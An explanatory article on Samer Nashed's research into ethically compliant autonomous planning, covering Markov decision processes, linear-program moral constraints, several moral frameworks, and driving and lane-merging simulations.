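# Samer Nashed on ethically compliant autonomous decision-making

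## Nashed's career and the planning model he works with

Samer Nashed researches robotics and planning. He is best known for his work on ethically compliant autonomous systems, which plan for a task, such as driving to an office, while a separate constraint, based on a moral theory, rules out some plans. He developed them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with Justin Svegliato, who was first author on the founding paper, and Shlomo Zilberstein, one of Nashed's two doctoral advisors.

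Nashed graduated from Swarthmore College in 2015 with a double major in physics and computer science, according to his CV, and then spent eight years at Amherst, earning a master's degree in 2019 and a doctorate in 2023. Roderic Grupen, who works on robot perception, was his other advisor. During those years Nashed interned at Nissan and Amazon, and he shares three US patents with colleagues from the two companies. His thesis is about simultaneous localization and mapping rather than ethics. This is the job of building a map of a place while working out where one is on it. No single method does this well everywhere. Lasers may work better in the dark, and cameras in clutter or bright light. Nashed proposed a robot that switches between several methods as conditions change.

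Only three of the thirteen conference papers on Nashed's 2024 CV are about ethics. One, *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), won a Distinguished Paper Award at AAAI, one of the main artificial intelligence conferences. Also in 2021, Nashed, Svegliato and four others ran a workshop on building and evaluating ethical robotic systems at the robotics conference IROS. The conference accepted another edition of the workshop for 2024.

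In November 2023, the month he defended his thesis, Nashed became a postdoctoral fellow at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. He joined the robotics lab that Liam Paull co-leads. The lab's interests include mapping, modelling uncertainty, and teaching robots new tasks, according to Mila's *Liam Paull* page.

### Learning how far away failure is

Much of Nashed's work in Montréal has been on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about serious dangers, such as cliffs. The usual remedy is to penalize each failure heavily, but this has a drawback that *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce. Nashed is the fifth of the paper's six authors and Paull is the last. ML Anthology's *Paull, Liam*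 page lists the paper under the 2025 ICLR conference.

The first example of the problem is a toy world, a grid of land and water where stepping into water ends the attempt with a penalty and only the goal square gives a reward. A standard learning agent fell in a few times early on and came to rate every square as dangerous. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When given one more number as input, the distance to the nearest water, the agent explored the island and found the best route.

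Real robots get no such number, so the agent learns a substitute. After each attempt, the program labels every state the agent passed through with the number of actions that remained before failure, or with a fixed maximum if no failure came. A neural network then learns to predict this number from the state. It outputs a probability distribution over the number of steps until failure, which the agent receives as an extra part of its input. The network is trained on data from many earlier versions of the agent's behaviour as well as the current one. A distribution trained only on current behaviour helped less, and a single number for the likelihood of failure did not help at all.

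Mani and colleagues tested four existing safe-learning algorithms with and without the network on four simulated tasks, averaging the results over five training runs. When they added the network to constrained policy optimization, one of the four algorithms, a robot hand learning to turn a pen dropped it about 4,800 times during training instead of 6,700. A simulated car's success rate rose from 9% to 47%, and its total collision cost fell by about a quarter. However, results varied widely between runs (plus or minus 34 percentage points on the 47%). With another of the algorithms, the car's success rate more than doubled but its collisions hardly changed, so the gain in task performance is clearer than the gain in safety.

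The learned network also carried over from one navigation task to another. Used unchanged, it sped up early learning on the new task but ended up performing worse than a network trained there from scratch, because the hazards were in different places. The paper also reports two other limits. The method classes a state at the start of a long, irreversible path to disaster as safe because the disaster is many steps away, and it does not distinguish between degrees of harm.

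On the *Current Projects* page of his website, Nashed lists a plan to extend the ethics framework to reinforcement learning. Mani and colleagues concede that an agent will probably break its constraints while it is still learning, so nobody can guarantee good behaviour during training. The ethics papers avoid this problem by assuming that the planner has a complete model of its world before it acts.

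### The Markov decision process

That model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which the mathematician Richard Bellman studied in the 1950s. An MDP describes step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each such move, and a function d(s) that gives the probability of starting in each state. The word "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The variables that together describe a state, such as speed or pedestrian traffic, are its state factors.

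Consider a smaller version of the simulated city that Svegliato and colleagues use. A car must get from home to an office along one mile of county road with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Turning onto the road takes 5 seconds. The car then finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It can drive at the limit, which takes 80 seconds, or at 55, which takes about 65. The four states are home, road with light traffic, road with heavy traffic, and office. The reward for each move is minus the number of seconds it takes. Once the car reaches the office, it stays there and receives zero reward.

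A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, for example "always drive at 55". The planner compares policies by their expected total discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Discounting favours earlier rewards and keeps the total finite even when the process never ends. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected total discounted reward from state s onwards.

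The best policy has a value function V* that satisfies the Bellman equation in every state s:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s' \in S} \big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]\,T(s,a,s')$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. In the car example, with γ = 0.9, the values can be calculated backwards from the office, which is worth 0. In both road states the choice is between −65 and −80, so each is worth −65 and the best action is to drive at 55. Home is worth −5 + 0.9 × (−65) = −63.5.

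The reward function measures only time, so the best policy, correctly calculated, speeds past pedestrians whether there are few or many.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The ethics work builds on another way to find the same policy, in which the unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu^s_a$ is the discounted number of times that a policy is expected to take action a in state s. A visit at the first step counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, the next as γ², and each is weighted by its probability. The policy that always drives at 55 has the following occupancy measures.

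| State and action | Occupancy measure | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, turn onto road | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Light traffic, drive at 55 | 0.72 | −65 | −46.8 |
| Heavy traffic, drive at 55 | 0.18 | −65 | −11.7 |
| Office, stay | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to −63.5, the value of home found above. A policy's worth is therefore a plain weighted sum of its occupancy measures, and the planner can search for the best set of measures directly:

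$$\max_{\mu} \; \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{a \in A} \mu^s_a \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a' \in A} \mu^{s'}_{a'} = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{a \in A} T(s,a,s')\,\mu^s_a \;\; \text{for every } s', \qquad \mu^s_a \ge 0$$

(The objective as printed in the 2021 paper lacks the factor T, which it needs in order to agree with the Bellman equation.)

The equality requires the visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Heavy traffic, for instance, has a starting chance of 0 and arrivals from home of 0.9 × 0.2 × 1, which gives the 0.18 in the table. Without this rule, the planner could count unlimited visits to high-reward states it cannot reach.

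The unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, so this is a linear program, which standard methods such as the simplex algorithm can solve. This is the "dual" form; in the "primal" form, the unknowns are the values of states. In the resulting policy, the probability of taking action a in state s is $\mu^s_a$ divided by the sum of the measures for all actions in s. If the 0.18 for heavy traffic were split into 0.09 at 55 and 0.09 at the limit, the car would choose each speed with probability 0.5 whenever it met heavy traffic.

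This form is useful for ethics because its unknowns include how often the car speeds past a crowd, so a developer can cap that frequency by adding one inequality.

### Earlier ways of giving a machine ethics

A more obvious fix is to change the reward function. Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty whenever the car does 55 in heavy traffic. Speeding saves 15 seconds, so a penalty of 14 changes nothing and a penalty of 16 stops the speeding altogether. No penalty reliably makes the car speed past crowds only occasionally. On a two-mile road, where speeding saves 30 seconds, the penalty of 16 no longer works. Svegliato and colleagues argue more generally that small changes to the objective can produce large changes in behaviour. They add that using one number for both task and ethics requires converting between things that may have no common measure.

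Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, defend a version of the reward approach without hand-set penalties. They suppose that there is one true ethical utility function, which is hidden from the agent. The agent must learn about it from observation while acting to maximise it. They model this as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only clues to the state it is in. Because the hidden function is a fixed fact about the world, the agent cannot make its goal easier by avoiding information, a fault that Stuart Armstrong had found in some earlier designs. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact best policy is impossible in general when the process has no end and impractical when it does, so a real system would have to approximate. Their proposal answers the worry about badly tuned penalties,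 but not the worry about a common measure, since everything of moral weight still has to be combined into one number.

Other researchers wrote ethics as rules in formal logic. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz designed a robot that rejects a command if it can prove from its rules that obeying would be unsafe. Abel and colleagues object that such a robot cannot reason about anything its builders left out of the rules, and has no way to act well when it is unsure what is right. Svegliato and colleagues avoid formal logic because it becomes hard to use as systems grow more complex. The objection about missing rules also applies to Svegliato and colleagues' approach, because a developer must still supply the forbidden states or the duties in advance.

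The ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed military robots, checks an action just before the robot takes it. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the motors and weapons that would carry it out. If the action is lethal, the governor tests it against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If it breaks none, the governor looks for a rule that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there isn't one. If the attack passes both tests, another routine searches for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone, and the governor vetoed the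 strike because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, it approved a strike on a convoy from a position that spared a hospital and an apartment building but might kill the people in a nearby taxi.

Later researchers adapted the idea to elder care and physical safety. Svegliato and colleagues call it myopic because it judges only the next action. For example, a car might take a road that passes a school at closing time, where it can only crawl among the children or stop and block traffic. A governor would detect the problem only once the car was on that road, whereas a planner that looks ahead can choose a different road before the car leaves home. Arkin's design partly addresses this, because the governor notifies the robot's planner after a veto and the planner can then replan, but by then the car is already outside the school.

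Svegliato and colleagues knew of only one earlier system that both started from explicit rules and looked ahead, which Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz (2018) built to handle conflicts between norms. It handles only norms, so it cannot represent a theory such as utilitarianism. It also gives numerical weights to both the norms and the task, so a large enough gain on the task could outweigh a norm.

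## Turning a moral theory into a constraint on plans

Svegliato and colleagues prevent moral norms from being outweighed by treating ethics as a constraint rather than as one weighted goal among others. Their ethically compliant autonomous system, or ECAS, finds the policy that does its task best among the policies that pass a moral test. It rejects any policy that fails the test, however much time that policy would save.

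An ECAS has three parts. The decision-making model describes the task and contains no ethics; for a car it includes the map, the speed limits and the travel times. The ethical context holds the information that a moral judgement needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle, written ρ, is a function that labels each policy moral or immoral in that context. The principle and its context together form an ethical framework, which approximates a theory from moral philosophy. The system then solves

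$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

where Π is the set of all policies. The answer is the optimal moral policy. A planner that ignored ρ would find the optimal amoral policy, which may or may not pass the test.

Apart from the objections to editing rewards, there are practical reasons to keep the ethics separate from the task model. A developer can replace the map without changing the ethics, or try another moral theory on the same map. It is also easier to check a rule about behaviour, such as "never drive at 55 past a crowd", than to work out what a penalty of 16 will do. In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, a two-page forerunner from 2020, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein wanted engineers to choose the task model and ethicists to choose the ethical context. The 2021 paper gives both jobs to the developer.

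### From a principle to an inequality

The developer first rewrites the moral principle as a constraint on occupancy measures. Svegliato and colleagues argue that this is always possible because the occupancy measures determine the policy. But the measures determine the policy only in states that it visits. In a state it never reaches, each action's share of the visits is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the constraint cannot regulate what the system would do there.

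The developer can add a linear constraint to the task's linear program and still solve it with standard methods. A nonlinear constraint needs nonlinear programming, which is generally harder. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that utilitarianism and Kantianism could use nonlinear principles, but all three frameworks in the 2021 paper are linear.

Obeying a moral principle usually makes the system worse at its task. The price of morality, ψ, measures by how much:

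$$\psi = \lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho} - V^{\pi^*} \rVert_\infty$$

The developer calculates the price of morality by comparing the values of the optimal moral and amoral policies in every state and taking the largest difference.

A system is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle. Otherwise it is unrealizable, and Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications, and perhaps to extend the task model or adjust the ethical context if that is safe. A realizable system may still be unable to complete its task while complying. The car in their simulations can stay where it is, so the system would be realizable even if a developer forbade every road.

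### Divine command theory

A small example, which is not one of the paper's experiments, makes the three frameworks easier to compare. A car must drive one mile along a city street with a speed limit of 25 mph. It can drive at 15, 25 or 35 mph, which takes 240, 144 or 103 seconds. Pedestrian traffic is heavy 20% of the time, and the car detects how heavy it is before choosing a speed. Ignoring turning, acceleration and discounting, a car without ethical constraints always drives at 35 mph and takes 103 seconds.

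Divine command theory holds that the morality of an action depends on whether a divine being commands or forbids it. The framework represents this with a set F of forbidden states. A policy is moral if it has no chance of entering any of them:

$$\rho_F(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S,\, f \in F} \big( T(s, \pi(s), f) = 0 \big)$$

The large wedge means "and", so the condition must hold for every state s and every forbidden state f. As a constraint on occupancy measures, it becomes $T(s,a,f)\,\mu^s_a = 0$ for every s, a and f. The car must never take an action that could lead to a forbidden state, even if the chance is one in a million.

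Suppose the developer forbids driving at 35 at all times, and at 25 in heavy traffic. The car now drives at 25 in light traffic and 15 in heavy traffic, and takes 163 seconds on average, 60 more than before. The price of morality is higher, at 137 seconds, because it depends on the worst state, in which the car has just met heavy traffic.

The formula fits any absolute prohibition, religious or not. The framework also leaves out half of the theory, since it can rule out states but cannot require the car to visit one.

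### Prima facie duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, which can conflict, and that none of them is absolute. The second framework follows him by allowing some neglect of duty. The developer supplies a set of duties Δ, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty is within the tolerance:

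$$\rho_\Delta(\pi) = \sum_{s \in S} d(s)\, J^{\pi}(s) \le \tau$$

$$J^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,\pi(s),s') \Big[ \sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \phi(\delta, s') + J^{\pi}(s') \Big]$$

Here $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties that the system neglects in state s′. J works like a value function, except that it adds up penalties instead of rewards. The constraint in the linear program multiplies each occupancy measure by the penalty that the action is expected to bring, and requires the sum to be at most τ. (Occupancy measures include the discount factor and J does not, so the program counts later penalties for a little less than the definition does.)

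In this example, the car on the city street has one duty, to drive carefully. It neglects this duty if it does 35 in any traffic or 25 in heavy traffic. The penalty is 5 in light traffic and 20 in heavy, and the tolerance is 2. The best policy uses the tolerance where each point of penalty saves the most time. Doing 35 instead of 25 in light traffic saves 41 seconds for 5 points, or 8.2 seconds a point. Doing 35 instead of 15 in heavy traffic saves 137 seconds for 20 points, or 6.9 seconds a point. The car therefore speeds only in light traffic, and then only half the time, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2, which is the full tolerance.

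| Constraint | Speed in light traffic | Speed in heavy traffic | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 35 | 103 s |
| 35 forbidden | 25 | 25 | 144 s |
| 35 forbidden, and 25 in heavy traffic | 25 | 15 | 163 s |
| Penalties of 5 (light) and 20 (heavy), tolerance 2 | 35 half the time, otherwise 25 | 15 | 147 s |
| Penalties of 5 and 5, tolerance 2 | 35 a quarter of the time, otherwise 25 | 35 | 128 s |

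With a penalty of 5 in both kinds of traffic, the car always speeds past crowds. Changing the penalty for heavy traffic by one point can also matter. At 17, the car speeds only in light traffic, but at 16, it speeds only in heavy traffic, five times out of eight. The tolerance caps the total penalty, but this framework shares a weakness of reward editing because the developer's numbers determine who bears the risk.

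The cap also applies only to the average. On any one trip, the car in the fourth row incurs a penalty of 0 or 5, never 2. A developer who wants an absolute ban on speeding past crowds would do better to add a separate prohibition, which is possible because a moral principle can combine several others with "and".

### Virtue ethics

In virtue ethics, the right action is the one that a virtuous person, acting in character, would take in a similar situation. The third framework borrows from robots that learn by demonstration. The developer supplies a set M of moral trajectories, which are records of the states that a moral exemplar passed through and the action the exemplar took in each. A policy is moral if some exemplar took the same action in the same state:

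$$\rho_M(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S} \alpha(s, \pi(s))$$

The function α(s, a) is true if at least one trajectory in M contains action a in state s. On the city street, an exemplar who drives at 25 in light traffic and 15 in heavy traffic would produce the same 163-second policy as the second prohibition.

Because α applies to one step at a time, a car can follow one exemplar to a junction and another after it, and so take a route neither drove. Read literally, the principle requires a demonstration for every state in the city. But the linear program ignores states the car never reaches, so it requires demonstrations only for states on the car's own routes.

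The constraint is $\mu^s_a \le [\alpha(s,a)]$, where the bracket is 1 if α is true and 0 if it is false. The 0 correctly rules out any action that no exemplar took. The 1 is too strict for actions that the car repeats, such as staying at the office, which had an occupancy measure of 8.1 in the county road example. Replacing the 1 with 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible occupancy measure, would fix this.

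### The driving simulations

Svegliato and colleagues tested the frameworks on three trips across a simulated city. Its city streets, county roads and highways have speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. The car can drive at the limit ("normal" speed) or 10 miles per hour below or above it ("low" and "high"). Every change of 10 miles per hour takes 2 seconds, and waiting anywhere but the destination adds 120 seconds.

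For divine command theory, the forbidden states were either high speed alone, or high speed plus normal speed in heavy traffic. The second framework had two duties: careful operation, as in the example above, and smooth operation, which the car neglects by driving slowly in light traffic. For virtue ethics, cautious exemplars drove at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, and proactive exemplars avoided highways and crowded places such as the school and the college. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the optimal amoral policy.

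| Framework | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | High speed forbidden | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| | Normal speed in heavy traffic also forbidden | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
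| | Cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

More prohibitions increase travel time and more tolerance reduces it, as they should. The stricter prohibitions and the cautious exemplars added exactly the same travel time on all three trips, although they belong to quite different moral theories. The added time depended on the content that the developer put into the theories.

On the one trip for which the paper shows routes, a car with a tolerance of 9 drove as carefully as it did under the stricter prohibitions, except on the first road. There it sometimes sped in light traffic, and it drove at the speed limit in heavy traffic. Driving 10 miles per hour faster saves 41 seconds a mile on a 25-mile-per-hour street but less than 6 on a 75-mile-per-hour highway, so unless the penalties depend on the type of road, a car with some tolerance will tend to speed on slow streets,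 where people are more likely to be walking.

The last row of the table does not fit the framework's definition. An action is acceptable if any exemplar took it, so adding exemplars cannot rule out a policy that was acceptable before, and the price of morality cannot rise. Yet when Svegliato and colleagues added the proactive exemplars, the price rose from 21% to 41% on the first trip and from 22% to 94% on the second. In the illustrated example, the car switched from a three-road route that included a highway to a five-road route.

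The most likely explanation is that the car had to imitate drivers who were both cautious and proactive, which leaves fewer acceptable actions. The paper defines the combined setting as a union of two sets, C ∪ P, as it does for forbidden states, but a union of exemplars makes the rule looser, while a union of forbidden states makes it stricter. The simulated behaviour is sensible in itself, but if a developer followed the printed definition, adding a proactive exemplar would not keep the car off highways.

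These simulations test whether the method follows the rules it is given and how much worse it performs its task as a result. The planner had a perfect model of the city, and nobody was asked whether the resulting driving was ethical.

### Seven experts and a software library

The paper's other experiment was a user study with seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew MDPs but had no experience in ethics. Each received a working model of the city and had to make the car meet two requirements on its way to the office. It could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did the task once by editing the reward function and once by setting the duties, penalties and tolerance of the prima facie framework, in random order.

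All the policies that the experts made with the framework were the best possible for the task and had exactly one violation on average. Most of the policies they made by editing rewards were either faster but broke the rule more than once, or too cautious and lost time. Using the framework took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for editing rewards.

Seven people is a very small sample, and the paper reports the two average times without any measure of variation. The choice of requirement also favoured the framework. "At most once on average" is a tolerance, which an expert could enter almost directly by setting the ordinary penalties and the tolerance to 1. The reward function has no equivalent setting. The car's state does not record whether it has already broken the rule, so a penalty cannot begin after the first violation, and the expert has to find by trial and error which roads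 to exempt. A plain ban on speeding would have been a fairer test, since a large enough penalty can enforce that too. The study is decent evidence that constraints are easier to use for rules about frequency, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of rule.

Svegliato and colleagues ran all their experiments with Morality.js, their open-source library. In its published example, a developer draws a small grid with a goal square, passes a list of three forbidden states to divine command theory, and calls a function that solves the problem. The developer can switch to another moral theory by changing one line of code. The 2020 forerunner used Morality.js for a robot crossing a library, with duties to stay quiet and keep its distance from people. The robot took a longer path than it would have without these duties, at a price of morality of 15.2%.

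### When the system is unsure of its state

So far, the car has always had correct information about how heavy the traffic is. Real sensors make mistakes, and the 2021 paper mentions partially observable MDPs as a possible task model for such cases. Qingyuan Lu, Svegliato, Nashed, Zilberstein and Stuart Russell addressed this problem in *Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability*, which Nashed's *Selected Publications* lists under ICRA 2024, a robotics conference.

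A planner that cannot see the true state works with a belief, a probability for each state given everything observed so far. After each action, it predicts how the probabilities have changed, then corrects them using the new observation. As *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains, this turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the planner can no longer list an occupancy measure for each one. Practical methods therefore approximate, for instance by considering only some of the beliefs the system could reach.

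The choice of moral framework matters more here, as the city street example shows. Suppose the car's sensor correctly identifies light or heavy traffic nine times out of ten. When it reads "light", there is still a 2.7% chance that the traffic is heavy. If the developer has forbidden driving at 25 in heavy traffic, and the rule allows no chance of entering a forbidden state, the car must drive at 15 on every trip, which takes 240 seconds instead of 163.

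The duties framework handles this better because it already uses averages. If the car follows its sensor, driving at 25 when the reading is "light" and 15 when it is "heavy", its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4, well within the tolerance of 2, and the average trip takes 169 seconds. A developer could make the prohibition workable by allowing a small probability of entering a forbidden state, but it would then no longer be absolute. Virtue ethics needs a different change, because an exemplar who could see the crowd clearly has not shown what to do when unsure whether one is there.

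## Counting the interests of other people

In the driving simulations, pedestrians appear only as a traffic level, light or heavy. The planner has no information about what they want or how the car's choices affect them. Some moral theories need this information. A utilitarian system, for example, cannot maximize total welfare without a list of those whose welfare counts. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) adds models of other agents to the ethical context and builds three new frameworks on them.

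### Who counts

The moral community is the set of agents whose interests count in a decision. Philosophers disagree about who belongs to it. Many utilitarians include animals, and a few philosophers have argued for including inanimate things. Nashed and colleagues leave the choice to the developer, who can then model a member i as a pair (Sᵢ, Vᵢ). Sᵢ is the set of states the member can be in, and Vᵢ is a value function that gives the member's welfare in each state.

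An inclusive system has such a model for every member of its moral community, a selective system for only some of them, and an exclusive system for none. The developer decides who the members are, so even an inclusive system can leave out people it affects. For example, if the developer lists only motorists, a car that models all of them is inclusive even if it ignores the people repairing the road.

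Exclusive systems also favour some people over others, but less visibly. A duty to tell the truth protects only those who can communicate. A duty to stay in lane protects passengers and other motorists, but it may do little for cyclists, road workers or a van that has stopped to unload. The duty of careful operation in the city simulations depends on pedestrian traffic, so a road full of cyclists would count as having light traffic, without anyone having decided to leave cyclists out. Nashed and colleagues argue that developers are less likely to forget people they have to list and model one by one, though this is much more work.

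A state-aware system has a model of the situations that other people can be in, such as their places in a queue. A value-aware system also has a measure of how good each situation is for them. A transition-aware system has a model of how its own actions change their situations. For example, if a car lets another one in, that driver moves forward and the drivers behind have to wait. After an accident, investigators could inspect this kind of model to find out whether the harm was among the outcomes it predicted.

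### The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism

Two of the frameworks are transition-aware. They use a correspondence function pᵢ(s, sᵢ), the probability that member i is in state sᵢ when the system is in state s, and an impact function fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′), the probability that the system's move from s to s′ takes the member from sᵢ to sᵢ′. From these the planner calculates the member's expected welfare now and after an action a:

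$$\hat V_i(s) = \sum_{s_i} p_i(s,s_i)\,V_i(s_i)$$

$$\check V_i^{a}(s) = \sum_{s_i} p_i(s,s_i) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{s_i'} f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')\,V_i(s_i')$$

The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. The framework turns this into a limit on harm, where I is the set of members with models:

$$\rho_G(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S} \bigwedge_{i \in I} \big( \hat V_i(s) - \check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s) \le \tau \big)$$

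No action may make any member worse off than before by more than the tolerance τ. This is only part of the traditional rule, because a system that leaves everybody's welfare unchanged passes this test, even though most people would want a stranger to help them in an emergency.

Act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. As a constraint, it requires every action to come within τ of the highest total available:

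$$\rho_U(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S} \Big( \sum_{i \in I} \check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} \sum_{i \in I} \check V_i^{a}(s) - \tau \Big)$$

Suppose an action would lower one driver's utility by 3 and raise another's by 5, while the alternative changes nothing. The action's total is +2 and the alternative's is 0, so act utilitarianism with zero tolerance requires the action. The Golden Rule with a tolerance of 1 forbids it because one driver loses 3, and another person's gain cannot offset that loss.

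The utilitarian framework always has a solution because some action always has the highest total. But that solution may do unlimited harm to one member or make the system useless at its task. The Golden Rule limits each member's loss from each action. It also lets a developer add a cyclist's model without changing the limits that protect the motorists. In the utilitarian framework, adding a member changes the total and can change what the car must do for everyone.

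Adding up welfare also requires a common scale. If the value functions have different scales, Nashed and colleagues suggest normalizing them and expressing the tolerance as a fraction. But if every member's scale runs from 0 to 1, a driver who might lose two minutes counts as much as a patient in an ambulance who might die.

Both principles apply to one action at a time, so the planner can identify the forbidden actions in advance and set their occupancy measures to zero. This makes the constraint linear, even for utilitarianism, which Svegliato and colleagues had thought might need a nonlinear constraint.

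### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of a society as if they did not know their own place in it. In the third framework, the developer lists some state factors as "veiled", for example which lane a car is in. Two states are equivalent, written s ~ sᵢ, if they match in every factor that is not veiled. The principle is

$$\rho_V(\pi) = \bigwedge_{i \in I} \bigwedge_{s \in S} \bigwedge_{s_i \in S_i} \big( s \sim s_i \Rightarrow |V^{\pi}(s) - V_i(s_i)| \le \tau \big)$$

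If the system and another agent differ only in veiled details, their expected values must differ by no more than τ. This constraint applies to values rather than actions, so it fits the primal form of the linear program.

The developer supplies the other agent's value Vᵢ as a fixed number. The system can narrow the gap only by changing its own value, so the formula doesn't reward it for making anyone else better off.

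### Merging at roadworks

Nashed and colleagues compared the frameworks in a simulation of two lanes merging into one. The moral community was every other vehicle within a certain distance. A vehicle's state consisted of its lane, its place in the queue, whether it was moving, and how many vehicles had yet to merge from each lane. A car with the right of way could continue or let a car from the other lane go first. Each vehicle received a penalty of 1 for every time step before it merged. Without a moral constraint, the car with the right of way always continued.

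The table shows the tolerances at which each framework produced each kind of policy when each queue had two places. "Mixed" means the car gave way in some states and continued in others.

| Framework | No solution | Always allow | Mixed | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | 0 to 0.48 | from 0.48 |
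| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | 0 to 0.50 | never | never | from 0.50 |
| Veil over lane | 0 to 1.69 | never | never | from 1.69 |
| Veil over whether moving | 0 to 1.50 | never | never | from 1.50 |
| Veil over both | 0 to 1.78 | never | never | from 1.78 |

The veil of ignorance never made the car give way. Nashed and colleagues call the framework strict, but the formula has a more basic problem when the other drivers' values come from the same selfish policy, as they do in the paper's example. The smallest tolerance that allows any solution also allows the car to ignore everyone else. Suppose that under selfish driving, a car with the right of way has an expected value of −2 and a car in the merging lane has −4. With a tolerance of 1, the car would need an expected value of at least −3 in the merging lane, but the best it can achieve there is −4, so no policy meets the requirement.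 With a tolerance of 2, selfish driving meets it. The framework might do better if the other drivers' values depended on what the car did.

The Golden Rule gave similar results when some states carried an extra risk of causing an accident. At low tolerances, no action was safe enough in at least one state, and the planner returned no plan. At 0.50 and above, the car always continued. Returning no plan is a safety feature, as Nashed and colleagues say, but it depends entirely on the developer setting the tolerance to 0.49 rather than 0.50.

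A higher tolerance sometimes changed the policy without lowering the price of morality, which is the largest loss of task value in any state. If the car loses 4 by giving way in one state and 2 in another, and a higher tolerance frees it from giving way only in the second, it does better overall but its largest loss is still 4. The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism shared only one policy, "always continue", and some policies did not appear at any tolerance. Nashed and colleagues concede that it is still hard to predict which policy a given principle will produce.

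### What happens when the models are poor

In another test, they replaced the models of other drivers with ones that treated every possibility as equally likely. Without useful information about where the other drivers were, the utilitarian car needed a tolerance of at least 23.43, rather than 3.80, to continue every time, and the Golden Rule had no solution at tolerances below 60. Without useful information about the car's effect on others, both frameworks let it continue every time, even with zero tolerance.

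In the utilitarian case, every action seems to affect other people equally, so none has a lower total than another and the test excludes nothing. This is worse than finding no solution, because the planner returns the selfish policy and labels it moral, and a developer who looked only at the label would not notice the problem.

Good models take a lot of computation to use. If all vehicles have the same number of states, the upper bound on computation for the two transition-aware frameworks grows with the fourth power of the number of states per vehicle, but only in proportion to the number of vehicles. The largest test had 14 vehicles with over 1,700 states each, for which the bound is more than 800 trillion operations for the Golden Rule and about 130 million for the veil of ignorance. In practice the planner needed far less time than the bounds suggest, because most transitions are impossible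 and it can skip them. With four vehicles and about 100 states each, it produced policies in under a second.

Planning for all 14 vehicles jointly would be much harder, because the number of combined states has 46 digits. Nashed and colleagues avoid this by modelling each member separately. A developer could save more time by counting fewer people or modelling them more crudely. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off, for any agent with limited resources, between how many entities it considers and how deeply it works out their interactions. The test with uninformative models shows that crude modelling can go badly wrong.

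*Accounting for Context* (2026) goes further and treats limited computing power as a reason to rely less on utilitarianism. It assumes that consequentialist theories cannot run efficiently, because the number of possible actions grows very quickly and because prediction takes a lot of computation under uncertainty and around other agents. The experiment largely avoids the first difficulty because the merging car has only two actions, but a car crossing a city would face it. Heavy computing demands are a reason not to build a system on a theory, but they are hardly evidence that the theory is false.

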